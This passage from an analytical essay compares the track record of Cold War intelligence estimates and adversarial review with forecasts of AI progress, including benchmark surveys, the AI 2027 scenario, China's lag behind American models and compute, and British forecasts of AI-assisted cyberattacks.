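Simple arithmetic improved the British analysts' forecasts more than ACH did. The analysts had given the four tribes probabilities that added up to far more than 100 percent. When Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami adjusted these to add up correctly, the average error fell from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9, with most of the benefit of averaging coming from the first three people. Some of that benefit was automatic, because averaging even random guesses reduces error by bringing them closer to the middle. But averaging the analysts' answers also ranked the tribes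 more accurately, unlike averaging random guesses.

Forecasting tournaments have shown that people can forecast better when their accuracy is measured. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes how the US intelligence agencies' research arm paid five university groups to compete at predicting world events between 2011 and 2015. The organisers judged them by Brier score. Pharmacy Times' *Teams Better Than Individuals at Intelligence Analysis, Research Finds* reports that the winning group collected more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 questions. Its teams did about 10 percent better than people working alone, and training in probability also helped. As in a review, the teams could share information and criticise one another, but unlike Team B, they also learned how accurate they had been.

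### Overcorrection

Governments often order a special review after a threat has surprised them, when agencies are under pressure not to be surprised again. Tetlock and Mellers describe the easiest response to this pressure as "don't make the last mistake". Analysts can do that by raising the alarm on weaker evidence, without getting any better at telling real threats from false ones.

Suppose analysts give each suspect country a score for how strongly the evidence points to a secret weapons programme. Scores average 0 for countries without a programme and 1 for countries that have one. Within each group, the scores follow a bell-shaped curve with a standard deviation of 1.

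| Rule | Real programmes detected | Innocent countries accused |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the alarm above 1.5 | 31% | 7% |
| Raise the alarm above 0 | 84% | 50% |
| Better evidence (real programmes average 2), alarm above 1 | 84% | 16% |

An agency that has missed a programme can switch from the first rule to the second. It will then detect far more real programmes, but it will also accuse half of the innocent countries. To detect as many with fewer false alarms, it needs better evidence or better reasoning, and reviewers don't provide either if they only tell analysts to worry more.

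Before the 1991 war, for example, analysts missed most of Iraq's nuclear programme, and in 2002 they accepted weak evidence that Iraq had restarted it.

Corrections to long-range forecasts can also come too late. In 1964 the agencies forecast far too few Soviet missiles for 1970, but nobody could be sure how large the error was until about 1970. By the time Team B met in 1976, the agencies' forecasts were already too high.

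Adversarial review can also push forecasts down. The panel of missile-gap doubters that Senator Moynihan imagined for 1962 would have been right about the gap, but it would probably have argued for lower forecasts just as the agencies were starting to underestimate the Soviet build-up.

General warnings about bias carry the same risk. Mandel and Tetlock worry that constantly telling analysts to beware of overconfidence will make them underconfident, which the Canadian analysts already were. A reviewer needs to know the direction and size of recent errors before deciding which way to push a forecast.

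These cases don't prove that most reviews overcorrect. If an agency's forecasts keep erring in the same direction, a panel that argues for the opposite direction will help. An outside panel in 1966 that argued for higher forecasts of Soviet ICBMs would have been right. Agencies could reduce the risk of overcorrecting by holding reviews at regular intervals instead of waiting for a failure, and by giving reviewers the scores of recent forecasts as well as the famous mistakes.

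### Review as a way to expose assumptions

Defenders of adversarial review can argue that its purpose is to show readers what an estimate depends on and what else could happen, rather than to produce better forecasts. Artner and colleagues compare this kind of intelligence work to a football scout's, who helps a coach prepare for the other team but does not predict who will win.

There is some evidence that it does. The RAND researchers examined 63 intelligence papers from 2013 and 2014, of which 18 used or mentioned structured techniques. Those 18 generally covered a wider range of outcomes, while in many of the others the analysts assumed that current trends would continue. In one CIA paper, a Team A and a Team B argued opposing views of a country's political future. The researchers thought the paper developed both arguments fully, but it left out whether the analysts really disagreed and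 what events would show which team was right.

This was a small pilot study, and it did not test whether the additional outcomes happened. Analysts may also have chosen the techniques for subjects that already had several plausible outcomes. Forecasters can easily make a range too broad to be much use, as the agencies did in their 1970 forecast of Soviet ICBMs.

Devil's advocacy may be particularly good at improving assumptions. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than groups using dialectical inquiry, but took longer to finish their plans. Both methods involve organised dissent, so the study does not show how either compares with ordinary discussion.

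A better test would randomly assign some estimates to adversarial review and leave the others to the usual process. Raters who did not know which estimates had gone through adversarial review would then judge how clearly each one stated its assumptions. *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* describes research by Marcoci and colleagues which found that individual raters judged the quality of intelligence reports unreliably and that at least three were needed. Years later, the researchers running the test would check whether the assumptions that failed were the ones the reviewers had questioned. They would also have to count the questioned assumptions that held up, because a reviewer who questioned every assumption would have questioned all the ones that failed.

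By this standard Team B had at least one success, since CIA analysts did the study of Soviet civil defence after the panel complained that it was missing. But no second panel had the job of questioning Team B's assumptions about how the Soviet Union would use the Backfire bomber. Team B also gave a number and a date in its forecast of Backfire production, so that forecast can't be excused as a way of exposing assumptions.

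## Forecasts of how fast AI will improve

Few forecasts of AI progress have come from red teams or rival panels like Team B. Most come from surveys, tournaments that reward accuracy, and researchers who write detailed scenarios. Nobody asked these forecasters to challenge an official estimate, so their record is better evidence about whether people who expect fast progress have been right than about whether adversarial review works.

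An AI forecast is pessimistic if it predicts fast growth in dangerous or general AI capability, even if the forecaster welcomes that growth. Most forecasts that can be checked against results are about benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems that developers use to compare AI models. A benchmark score is as definite as a count of missiles and much easier to obtain.

### Contests and surveys before ChatGPT

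In 2016 researchers asked 352 AI scientists when machines would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high school essay. After the release of ChatGPT, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their forecasts of progress "just right" overall.

The forecasting website Metaculus later ran a cash-prize tournament that the foundation Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. The forecasts showed no overall bias, but they underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. Prieto doubts that the overestimates mean much, because some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that do little AI work, and the number of new papers in a given half-year depends partly on conference deadlines.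 The forecasts were also not very good, and were only slightly more accurate than spreading the probability evenly over the whole range.

The first famous underestimate came from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, organised in 2021. Professional forecasters expected the best AI model to score 12.7 percent by June 2022 on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems for school students, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). That month a Google model scored about 50 percent. The overestimate ratio is 0.25, lower than for the agencies' 1964 forecast of Soviet ICBMs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes Steinhardt's finding that the results fell in "the far right tail" of what the forecasters had thought possible. Forecasts in a second contest, for 2023, were also too low.

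### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test from June to October 2022. According to its report *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part. Some were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. Others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. The organisers rewarded participants for persuading one another as well as for accuracy, which made the tournament more like an organised debate than most.

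By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. Four of those were about AI benchmarks or mathematics contests. The table, from the institute's summary *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the average probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
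| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If forecasters were too high as often as too low, they would give scores at least as good as the actual ones about a 50 percent chance on average over many such questions. Both groups' averages were well below that, and the superforecasters' was lower still. But the four questions are related, so anyone who underestimated language models in general would have got them all wrong.

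The same people who underestimated progress in AI overestimated it in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. The participants were therefore not generally sceptical of new technology. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on carbon capture. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

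Individual participants did not beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that it beat the algorithm either. The institute also found that accuracy on the short-range questions was almost uncorrelated with how likely a participant thought a global catastrophe was by 2100.

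### A survey of people who expected fast progress

Respondents to another survey, held around the start of 2025, were much more pessimistic in the sense used here. The website AI Digest recruited 421 people, mostly through social media and its newsletter. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10 percent chance that this would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. They forecast five benchmark scores for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared their forecasts with the results.

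Like Wohlstetter's correction for Soviet missiles, the last column of the table leaves out what already existed. It divides the gain people forecast by the gain that occurred, so a figure below 1 means they expected too little progress. The starting scores include those of o3, a model OpenAI announced as the survey was starting.

| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result | Overestimate ratio | Forecast gain ÷ actual gain |
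|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.09 | 1.8 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 | 0.96 |

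By either measure this is a good record for a year of rapid change. The largest miss in percentage points was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. Some forecasters had not looked at the existing trend and had assumed that a hard test would stay hard. Others misjudged AI companies' intentions, expecting them to avoid publishing high hacking scores because these might bring unwelcome scrutiny.

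The participants also forecast how OpenAI would rate the dangers of its own models. They gave a 60 percent chance that its cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, and a 65 percent chance that its rating for models acting on their own would do the same. Both ratings rose. They gave only a 30 percent chance that the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, but it did. Even people who worried about AI catastrophe underestimated how fast this danger would grow.

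Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected them later, and the small difference between the groups could easily have been due to chance. People can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about how much the tests matter.

### *AI 2027*

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming, then takes over AI research during 2027, and quickly becomes far more capable than people. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, had written another scenario in 2021. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, that scenario could pass four years later for a slightly garbled history of the period.

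*AI 2027* is about as pessimistic as detailed AI forecasts get, but its authors meant it to show the most likely course of events, not the worst case. Their median dates were later. For example, Eli Lifland, another author, put his median date for a superhuman programmer at 2030. Many readers still took 2027 as the group's forecast, much as readers of the Rumsfeld Commission's report dropped the condition from its five-year warning.

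In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario by estimating the pace of real progress as a fraction of the scenario's pace. At a pace of 0.75, progress that takes a year in the scenario takes 16 months in reality. The project put the overall pace at about 0.65. Weighting all 15 predictions equally would have given 0.75, but seven were about computing power, and the project did not want these to dominate.

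Programming scores fell short of the forecast most clearly. In the scenario, the best model reached 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72 percent, but the best real score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

The grade for another important measure, how long a task AI models can complete, depends on which version of the forecast one uses. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates their "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete with a given rate of success, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The graph shared in 2025 contained an error and showed the time horizon growing faster than the forecast's own model implied. Real progress was 0.66 times as fast as that graph showed, but 1.04 times as fast as a corrected path for the same scenario.

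The authors reported both figures. The corrected one is a fairer test of their reasoning, but readers in 2025 saw the wrong graph, and anyone who planned around it would have expected progress to be about 50% faster than it was.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their forecasts later during 2025. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they moved them earlier again because programming agents had improved faster than they expected. Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human programmers, went from late 2029 to mid-2028.

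In a second grading in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace at 0.7 to 0.9 in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Some of the improvement may come from dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the poor one for SWE-bench, and the computing predictions for late 2025. They said their biggest error was about how prominent AI would become in the public's mind, at least as measured by the survey they had chosen. They had also expected the Chinese government to merge the country's AI projects by then, but saw no sign that it had.

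In November METR estimated that Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, was improving its models about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4 percent chance. By this measure, the forecasters who had seemed too pessimistic in February now appeared to have underestimated the pace of AI progress.

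METR is uncertain about its estimate, though, and would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If the true figure is 1.3, AI accounts for a factor of only about 1.2. All the authors now think that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance somewhat below 50 percent and worries that some people are overreacting to one report.

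Even the harshest of these grades compares well with those of the missile forecasts. The Rumsfeld Commission is popularly read as forecasting that North Korea would build an ICBM in five years. North Korea took 19, which is 0.26 times the forecast pace.

### Which forecasters came closest

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd compared the main groups' forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had done better but still underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly overestimated it, and in Todd's view only slightly.

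Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders expected within six months happened in six to 18 months. By that rule, the delays were at most a year, but some developments took three times as long as predicted. The leaders see new models before anyone else, but they also have a reason to impress investors, so their forecasts may be well informed and still overestimate how fast AI will improve.

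Todd, who writes about the prospects for advanced AI, argued in March 2025 that human-level AI was a real possibility by 2030. Critics called this hype. In August 2025 Todd predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a mathematics test, would be 32 percent at the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. The best score reached 94 percent in September 2026. Todd also predicted a score of 23 percent by the end of 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, and models passed 50 percent a year before then. Most other forecasters predicted even lower scores on both tests.

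Nearly everyone underestimated how fast AI would progress in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who had predicted such a breakthrough, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had dismissed his forecast as "pure fantasy".

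The order of the groups has changed over time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that in the early 2020s experts underestimated progress by even more than the forecasters in Steinhardt's contests. By spring 2026, superforecasters had come to expect faster progress than experts did on some questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time by 2028. Experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2037.

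The same survey included a shorter-term question about the longest task a model would complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.5 hours among superforecasters, 3.4 among experts and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR measured a new model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. This exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year less than three weeks after it was made.

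Superforecasters also expected the fastest AI progress in forecasting itself. Their median date for AI to beat a superforecaster baseline was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public, according to *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* by Good Judgment, a forecasting company that employs superforecasters. By July 2026 AI systems had matched that baseline, and in September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the baseline dates from 2024 and that human forecasters have improved since. That is a fair objection to the claim that AI now equals the best human forecasters, but it doesn't make the slower forecasts more accurate, because the question was about the 2024 baseline.

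Superforecasters probably started so low because most of them had made their names in geopolitics, where things usually change little. In the 2022 tournament, an algorithm that forecast no change did as well as a typical participant. Expecting little change works badly for a quantity that doubles every few months, and by 2026 many superforecasters had evidently recognized this.

A group's median also hides a lot of disagreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median forecasts for the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro were low, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60 percent by 2030. Individual forecasters also tend to be overconfident. The computer security researcher Carlini (2025) asked readers for ranges they were 90 percent confident in. On one question about programming contests, the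 ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could contain the answer. Forecasters who expected fast progress and those who expected slow progress both made this mistake.

### Revenue and effects on work

Forecasters have underestimated AI companies' revenue by more than they underestimated most benchmark scores. In the survey that Epoch AI graded, the median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, which gives an overestimate ratio of 0.53. The organisers had given participants an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion, but this explains only a small part of the error. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold, and even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion.

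Forecasts of AI companies' revenue were mostly too low again in 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by December, but the two passed $100 billion in July. *AI 2027* had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Anthropic was then earning about $65 billion. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may be too high, unlike his earlier forecasts.

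Forecasts of AI's effects on everyday work have been more accurate. Most participants in one panel expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7 percent. Todd and most other forecasters also expected no large effect on economic output or total employment by now, and Todd finds that there has been none. People who expected fast progress in AI did not necessarily expect the economy to change as fast.

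Some forecasters at first overestimated how much AI would help programmers. *AI 2027* assumed a sizeable speed-up in AI research by the end of 2025, but even its estimate of the speed-up at the start of that year was later lowered. In an experiment by METR, experienced programmers took longer with early-2025 AI tools than without them. By April 2026, however, Anthropic's staff were reporting that AI made them about four times as fast. Employees may well exaggerate such figures, but the trend was steep, and research speed was the measure on which METR's report at the time found actual progress ahead of the scenario.

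Progress on practical tasks outside programming has been less predictable. In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra made ten predictions for the year, giving five about an 80 percent chance and five about 20 percent. She scored them in August in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had completed a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at that year's mathematical olympiad. It had probably produced a simple computer game, and it had done mathematics good enough for a leading journal, though its writing may have fallen short of that standard. It was unclear whether AI could organise a child's birthday party from start to finish, and it clearly could not yet organise a wedding.

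Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than she had expected. If her probabilities were right, about five of the ten predictions should come true by the end of December. By mid-August, two clearly had and two others arguably had, which is a modest surprise. She underestimated progress mostly in mathematics.

### Why most of the errors ran low

Benchmark scores often follow an S-shaped curve, which makes them easy to underestimate. If a model solves a share *s* of the problems, its odds of solving one are s/(1 − s). Under steady progress, the odds grow by about the same factor *k* every year:

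odds after *t* years = starting odds × k^t

On such a curve, going from 2 to 4 percent takes about as much progress as going from 10 to 18 percent. Todd admits overlooking this and mistaking small early gains for slow progress.

The curve only helps a forecaster who also chooses the right trend. FrontierMath scores were 2 percent in late 2024, jumped to 24 percent with OpenAI's o3 model, and reached 40.7 percent by the end of 2025. A forecaster who started from 2 percent would have seen the odds grow 34-fold in a year and predicted about 90 percent for September 2026. One who started from 24 percent would have seen them grow only 2.2-fold and predicted 55 percent. The first forecast was close to the actual 94 percent, but little in the data at the time showed which starting point to use. Todd had a similar problem in 2025. AI progress had sped up the year before, nobody knew whether it would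 stay fast, and Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one.

Forecasts of fast AI progress also had an advantage over worst-case forecasts of weapons. The 1957 missile estimate assumed that the Soviet Union would build as many ICBMs as it could, but the Soviets chose not to. People who forecast fast AI progress made much the same assumption about AI companies, and the companies did try to go as fast as they could. The AI Futures Project found that computing power had grown mostly on schedule. It also found that the leading American companies were only zero to two months apart, closer than the three to nine months in the scenario, so any company that slowed down risked falling behind.

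AI forecasters also had much better evidence than US analysts of Soviet missiles, who had to guess from a few photographs and could hold on to a wrong estimate for years. AI companies publish their models' test scores, and outsiders can test the models within weeks of release, so a forecaster who is wrong finds out quickly. Forecasters don't have this advantage with programmes that rival states or companies keep secret.

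However, the comparison makes the AI forecasts look better than they were in one respect. The weapon counts were often upper bounds, which should be too high most of the time, while most AI forecasts were medians, which should be too low about half the time. The AI forecasts are more like the agencies' best guesses about Soviet ICBMs in the mid-1960s. Both were too low because the forecasters expected rapid growth to level off.

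The errors may also have more to do with benchmarks than with AI. Researchers design tests around problems that current models fail, and companies then train their models to do well on them. Cotra notes that she chose milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Prieto's results fit this explanation, since forecasters in that tournament underestimated only benchmarks.

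But it can't be the whole explanation. Companies worked especially hard on SWE-bench Verified, yet it was the only score that people in the 2025 survey overestimated. The same people underestimated revenue, which isn't a benchmark, by almost half. Customers may pay for products that disappoint them, but they are unlikely to increase their spending fivefold in a year because of a test score. The explanation works better for predictions about weddings and birthday parties, where there is no score to train for and progress has been slower.

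The short period is a more serious problem. Most of the underestimates date from after 2021, and many of those from 2025 and 2026 have a single cause, the faster trend that began in 2024, so they are no more independent than Wohlstetter's 51 predictions of Soviet forces. The 2016 survey and the first Metaculus tournament showed no overall tendency to underestimate progress. Earlier forecasts of fast progress did badly. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's models, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five to ten years, but hospitals still employ many radiologists.

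The next questions from the 2022 tournament resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9 percent chance and the superforecasters 1 percent.

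## Forecasts of what rivals and attackers can do with AI

A government planning against an adversary needs to know more than how good the best AI model will be. A rival state may reach the same level months or years later, and criminals or terrorists may get little practical use from a model that does well on tests. Enough time has passed to check some forecasts on each of these points.

### How far China trails

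In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, warned a security conference that China would catch up with the United States in AI by 2020 and be ahead by 2025, according to the AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race*. The World Economic Forum's *The US is losing to China in the AI race* (2017) reports that Schmidt said in the same speech that the United States would keep its lead for another five years. Both forecasts were too early, since Epoch AI found that from 2023 to early 2026 Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, and never by less than four.

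Schmidt later made the opposite mistake. After a meeting about China's progress, he was convinced the country was two to two and a half years behind the United States, but the longest gap Epoch AI has measured is 14 months. He withdrew that estimate when Chinese companies released models close to the best American ones, which he had never thought possible, according to CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*. By November 2024 he was saying that Chinese developers had apparently found enough chips, The Harvard Crimson (2024) reported.

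In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model, which ranked third in the world on one general index, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the blogger scaling01 (2026).

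A high general ranking doesn't refute a claim about hacking, but two direct measurements of hacking ability came out near Amodei's lower figure. Both measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind closed ones, and the leading open-weight models were Chinese. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested GLM-5.2, released in June, and reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that it performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) put the lag for its successor, GLM-5.3, at six to seven months. A planner who had assumed nine months, the middle of Amodei's range, would have expected more time to prepare than there was.

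Anthropic, Amodei's company, also has a stake in the subject because it wants tighter controls on chip exports to China. It argues that these controls might lock in an American lead of 12 to 24 months. That would be longer than almost any gap measured so far, but nobody can score the forecast unless governments adopt the policy.

Others expected the gap to disappear. Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, predicted the date in the title of a blog post, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that the best open-weight model was still 93 days behind on that day.

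### Why the measures disagree

Researchers' figures for the open-weight lag vary widely. Some of those below come from *Open-weight models*, a collection of Epoch AI's findings.

| What was compared | Date | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index, on the day of release (Raschka) | 4 November 2026 | 64 days |
| General index, a month later (Raschka) | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| General index (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
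| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | June 2026 model | 4 months |
| Long simulated attacks (AISI) | June 2026 model | just under 7 months |
| Hacking index (Lee and Barry) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Furniture assembly from photographs (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | about 7 months |

Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached its score. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so the first two rows both describe Kimi K3.1 Pro. The lag doesn't show how long the model's makers will need to catch up. In December, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and the best closed model scored 368. If the next 31 points are unusually hard to gain, open-weight models could take much longer than three months to gain them.

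The measured lag of open models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Companies that train most for public tests probably get inflated scores on them. The lag in hacking was also longer on AISI's simulated attacks, where a model must carry out dozens of steps in order, than on its short tasks. But AISI had few such simulations and treats that comparison as weaker evidence.

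Some measures make the gap look smaller than it does when expressed as a time lag. The Next Web (2026) reported Stanford University's finding that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percent in March 2026. The two models scored 1,503 and 1,464 on a ranking based on people's preferences, and the difference is 2.7 percent of the lower score. That percentage means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If the scale works like chess ratings, a 39-point lead means people would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time.

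An adversary also has to be able to run the model. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimated a lag of 4.4 months using models hosted in large data centres. The recommended setup for one such model, Kimi K3, needs at least 64 specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leader on a general index, and the best that fits on one chip was 23 points below. The 4.4-month estimate is therefore a better guide to what a state can do than to what a small gang can do on its own machines, though the gang may be able to rent access.

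All these comparisons leave out models that companies have built but not released. If American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do, the true gap between the countries is wider than the gap between their released models.

### Chips and data centres

China is much further behind in computing power. In November 2026 Epoch AI studied Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site can do as much computing as about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which is 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American site, Colossus 2.

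Epoch's analysts worked much as the missile analysts of the 1960s had. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains that they measured the cooling equipment in satellite photographs and calculated how much power it could support. They could not see the chips, so they estimated those partly from Huawei's sales. The substation and backup generators let them check their estimate of the power but not of the chips.

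Forecasts of Chinese chip production have done well so far. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, forecast that Huawei's output in 2026 would equal about 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power. It assumed very high production, so the forecast was close to a worst case from the American point of view. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports that Epoch AI now puts the figure at under 4 percent. The forecast held as an upper bound and was close enough to be useful, unlike the 1957 bound on Soviet missiles.

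The same report describes a study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, which gave the United States about 16 times as much computing power for training AI but a lead of only 6.5 months in the models themselves. To compare the two, one can turn the ratio into time:

lead in years = ln(ratio) / ln(annual growth factor)

If the leader's computing power grows fourfold each year, a 16-fold advantage amounts to a two-year lead. Chinese developers have evidently made up most of that lead in other ways. The institute's researchers emphasise distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, equivalent to about a million H100s in 2026, which photographs of Inner Mongolia would not show.

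Computing power also determines how many copies of a model a country can run. China could have a model almost as good as the best American one but be able to run far fewer AI agents at once. Forecasters would therefore need to consider both benchmark scores, which measure how good the model is, and data centres, which limit how many agents China can run.

Even China's total compute is uncertain. For ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, two analysts made separate estimates, one by counting chips and the other by estimating how many chips Chinese companies would need. Both arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but they claim to be right only to within a factor of ten. The Institute for Progress puts the total at 4.6 million.

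### British forecasts of cyberattacks

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, published two forecasts of how AI would affect cyberattacks. In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), it judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years, mostly by improving existing methods. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025), it again expected attacks to become more frequent and intense, but considered fully automated, advanced attacks unlikely before 2027.

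On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in attacks using AI agents since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open-weight models, or with illicitly resold access to closed ones. The NCSC said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel. It also said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

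Both forecasts were right about the kind of threat, but their timing is harder to judge. The rise fell within the period covered by the 2025 forecast but began about eight months after the period covered by the 2024 forecast had ended. Serious attacks had already increased before then. The NCSC handled 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before. But the NCSC did not attribute that increase to AI, and nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without AI. The 2024 forecast also gave no figure, so any increase would have matched it.

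The forecast about automation was bolder. British intelligence assessors use "unlikely" for a probability of about 25 to 35 percent, so they had allowed for a substantial chance of being wrong. Six months later Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used its model Claude to do 80 to 90 percent of the work in a campaign against about 30 organisations. People still made the main decisions, so the attack was not fully automated, but it came closer than most readers would have expected from the forecast.

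The open-weight lag gives another way to forecast attacks. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that was exceptionally good at hacking. Given AISI's lag of four to seven months, a comparable open-weight model would arrive between August and November. AISI warned that it could not predict from its measurements whether open-weight models would match that jump in ability. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert, who writes about open-weight AI, judged that GLM-5.3 had matched it, apparently by early September. The NCSC's rise began that month, which fits the forecast but doesn't show how many of the attackers used GLM-5.3.

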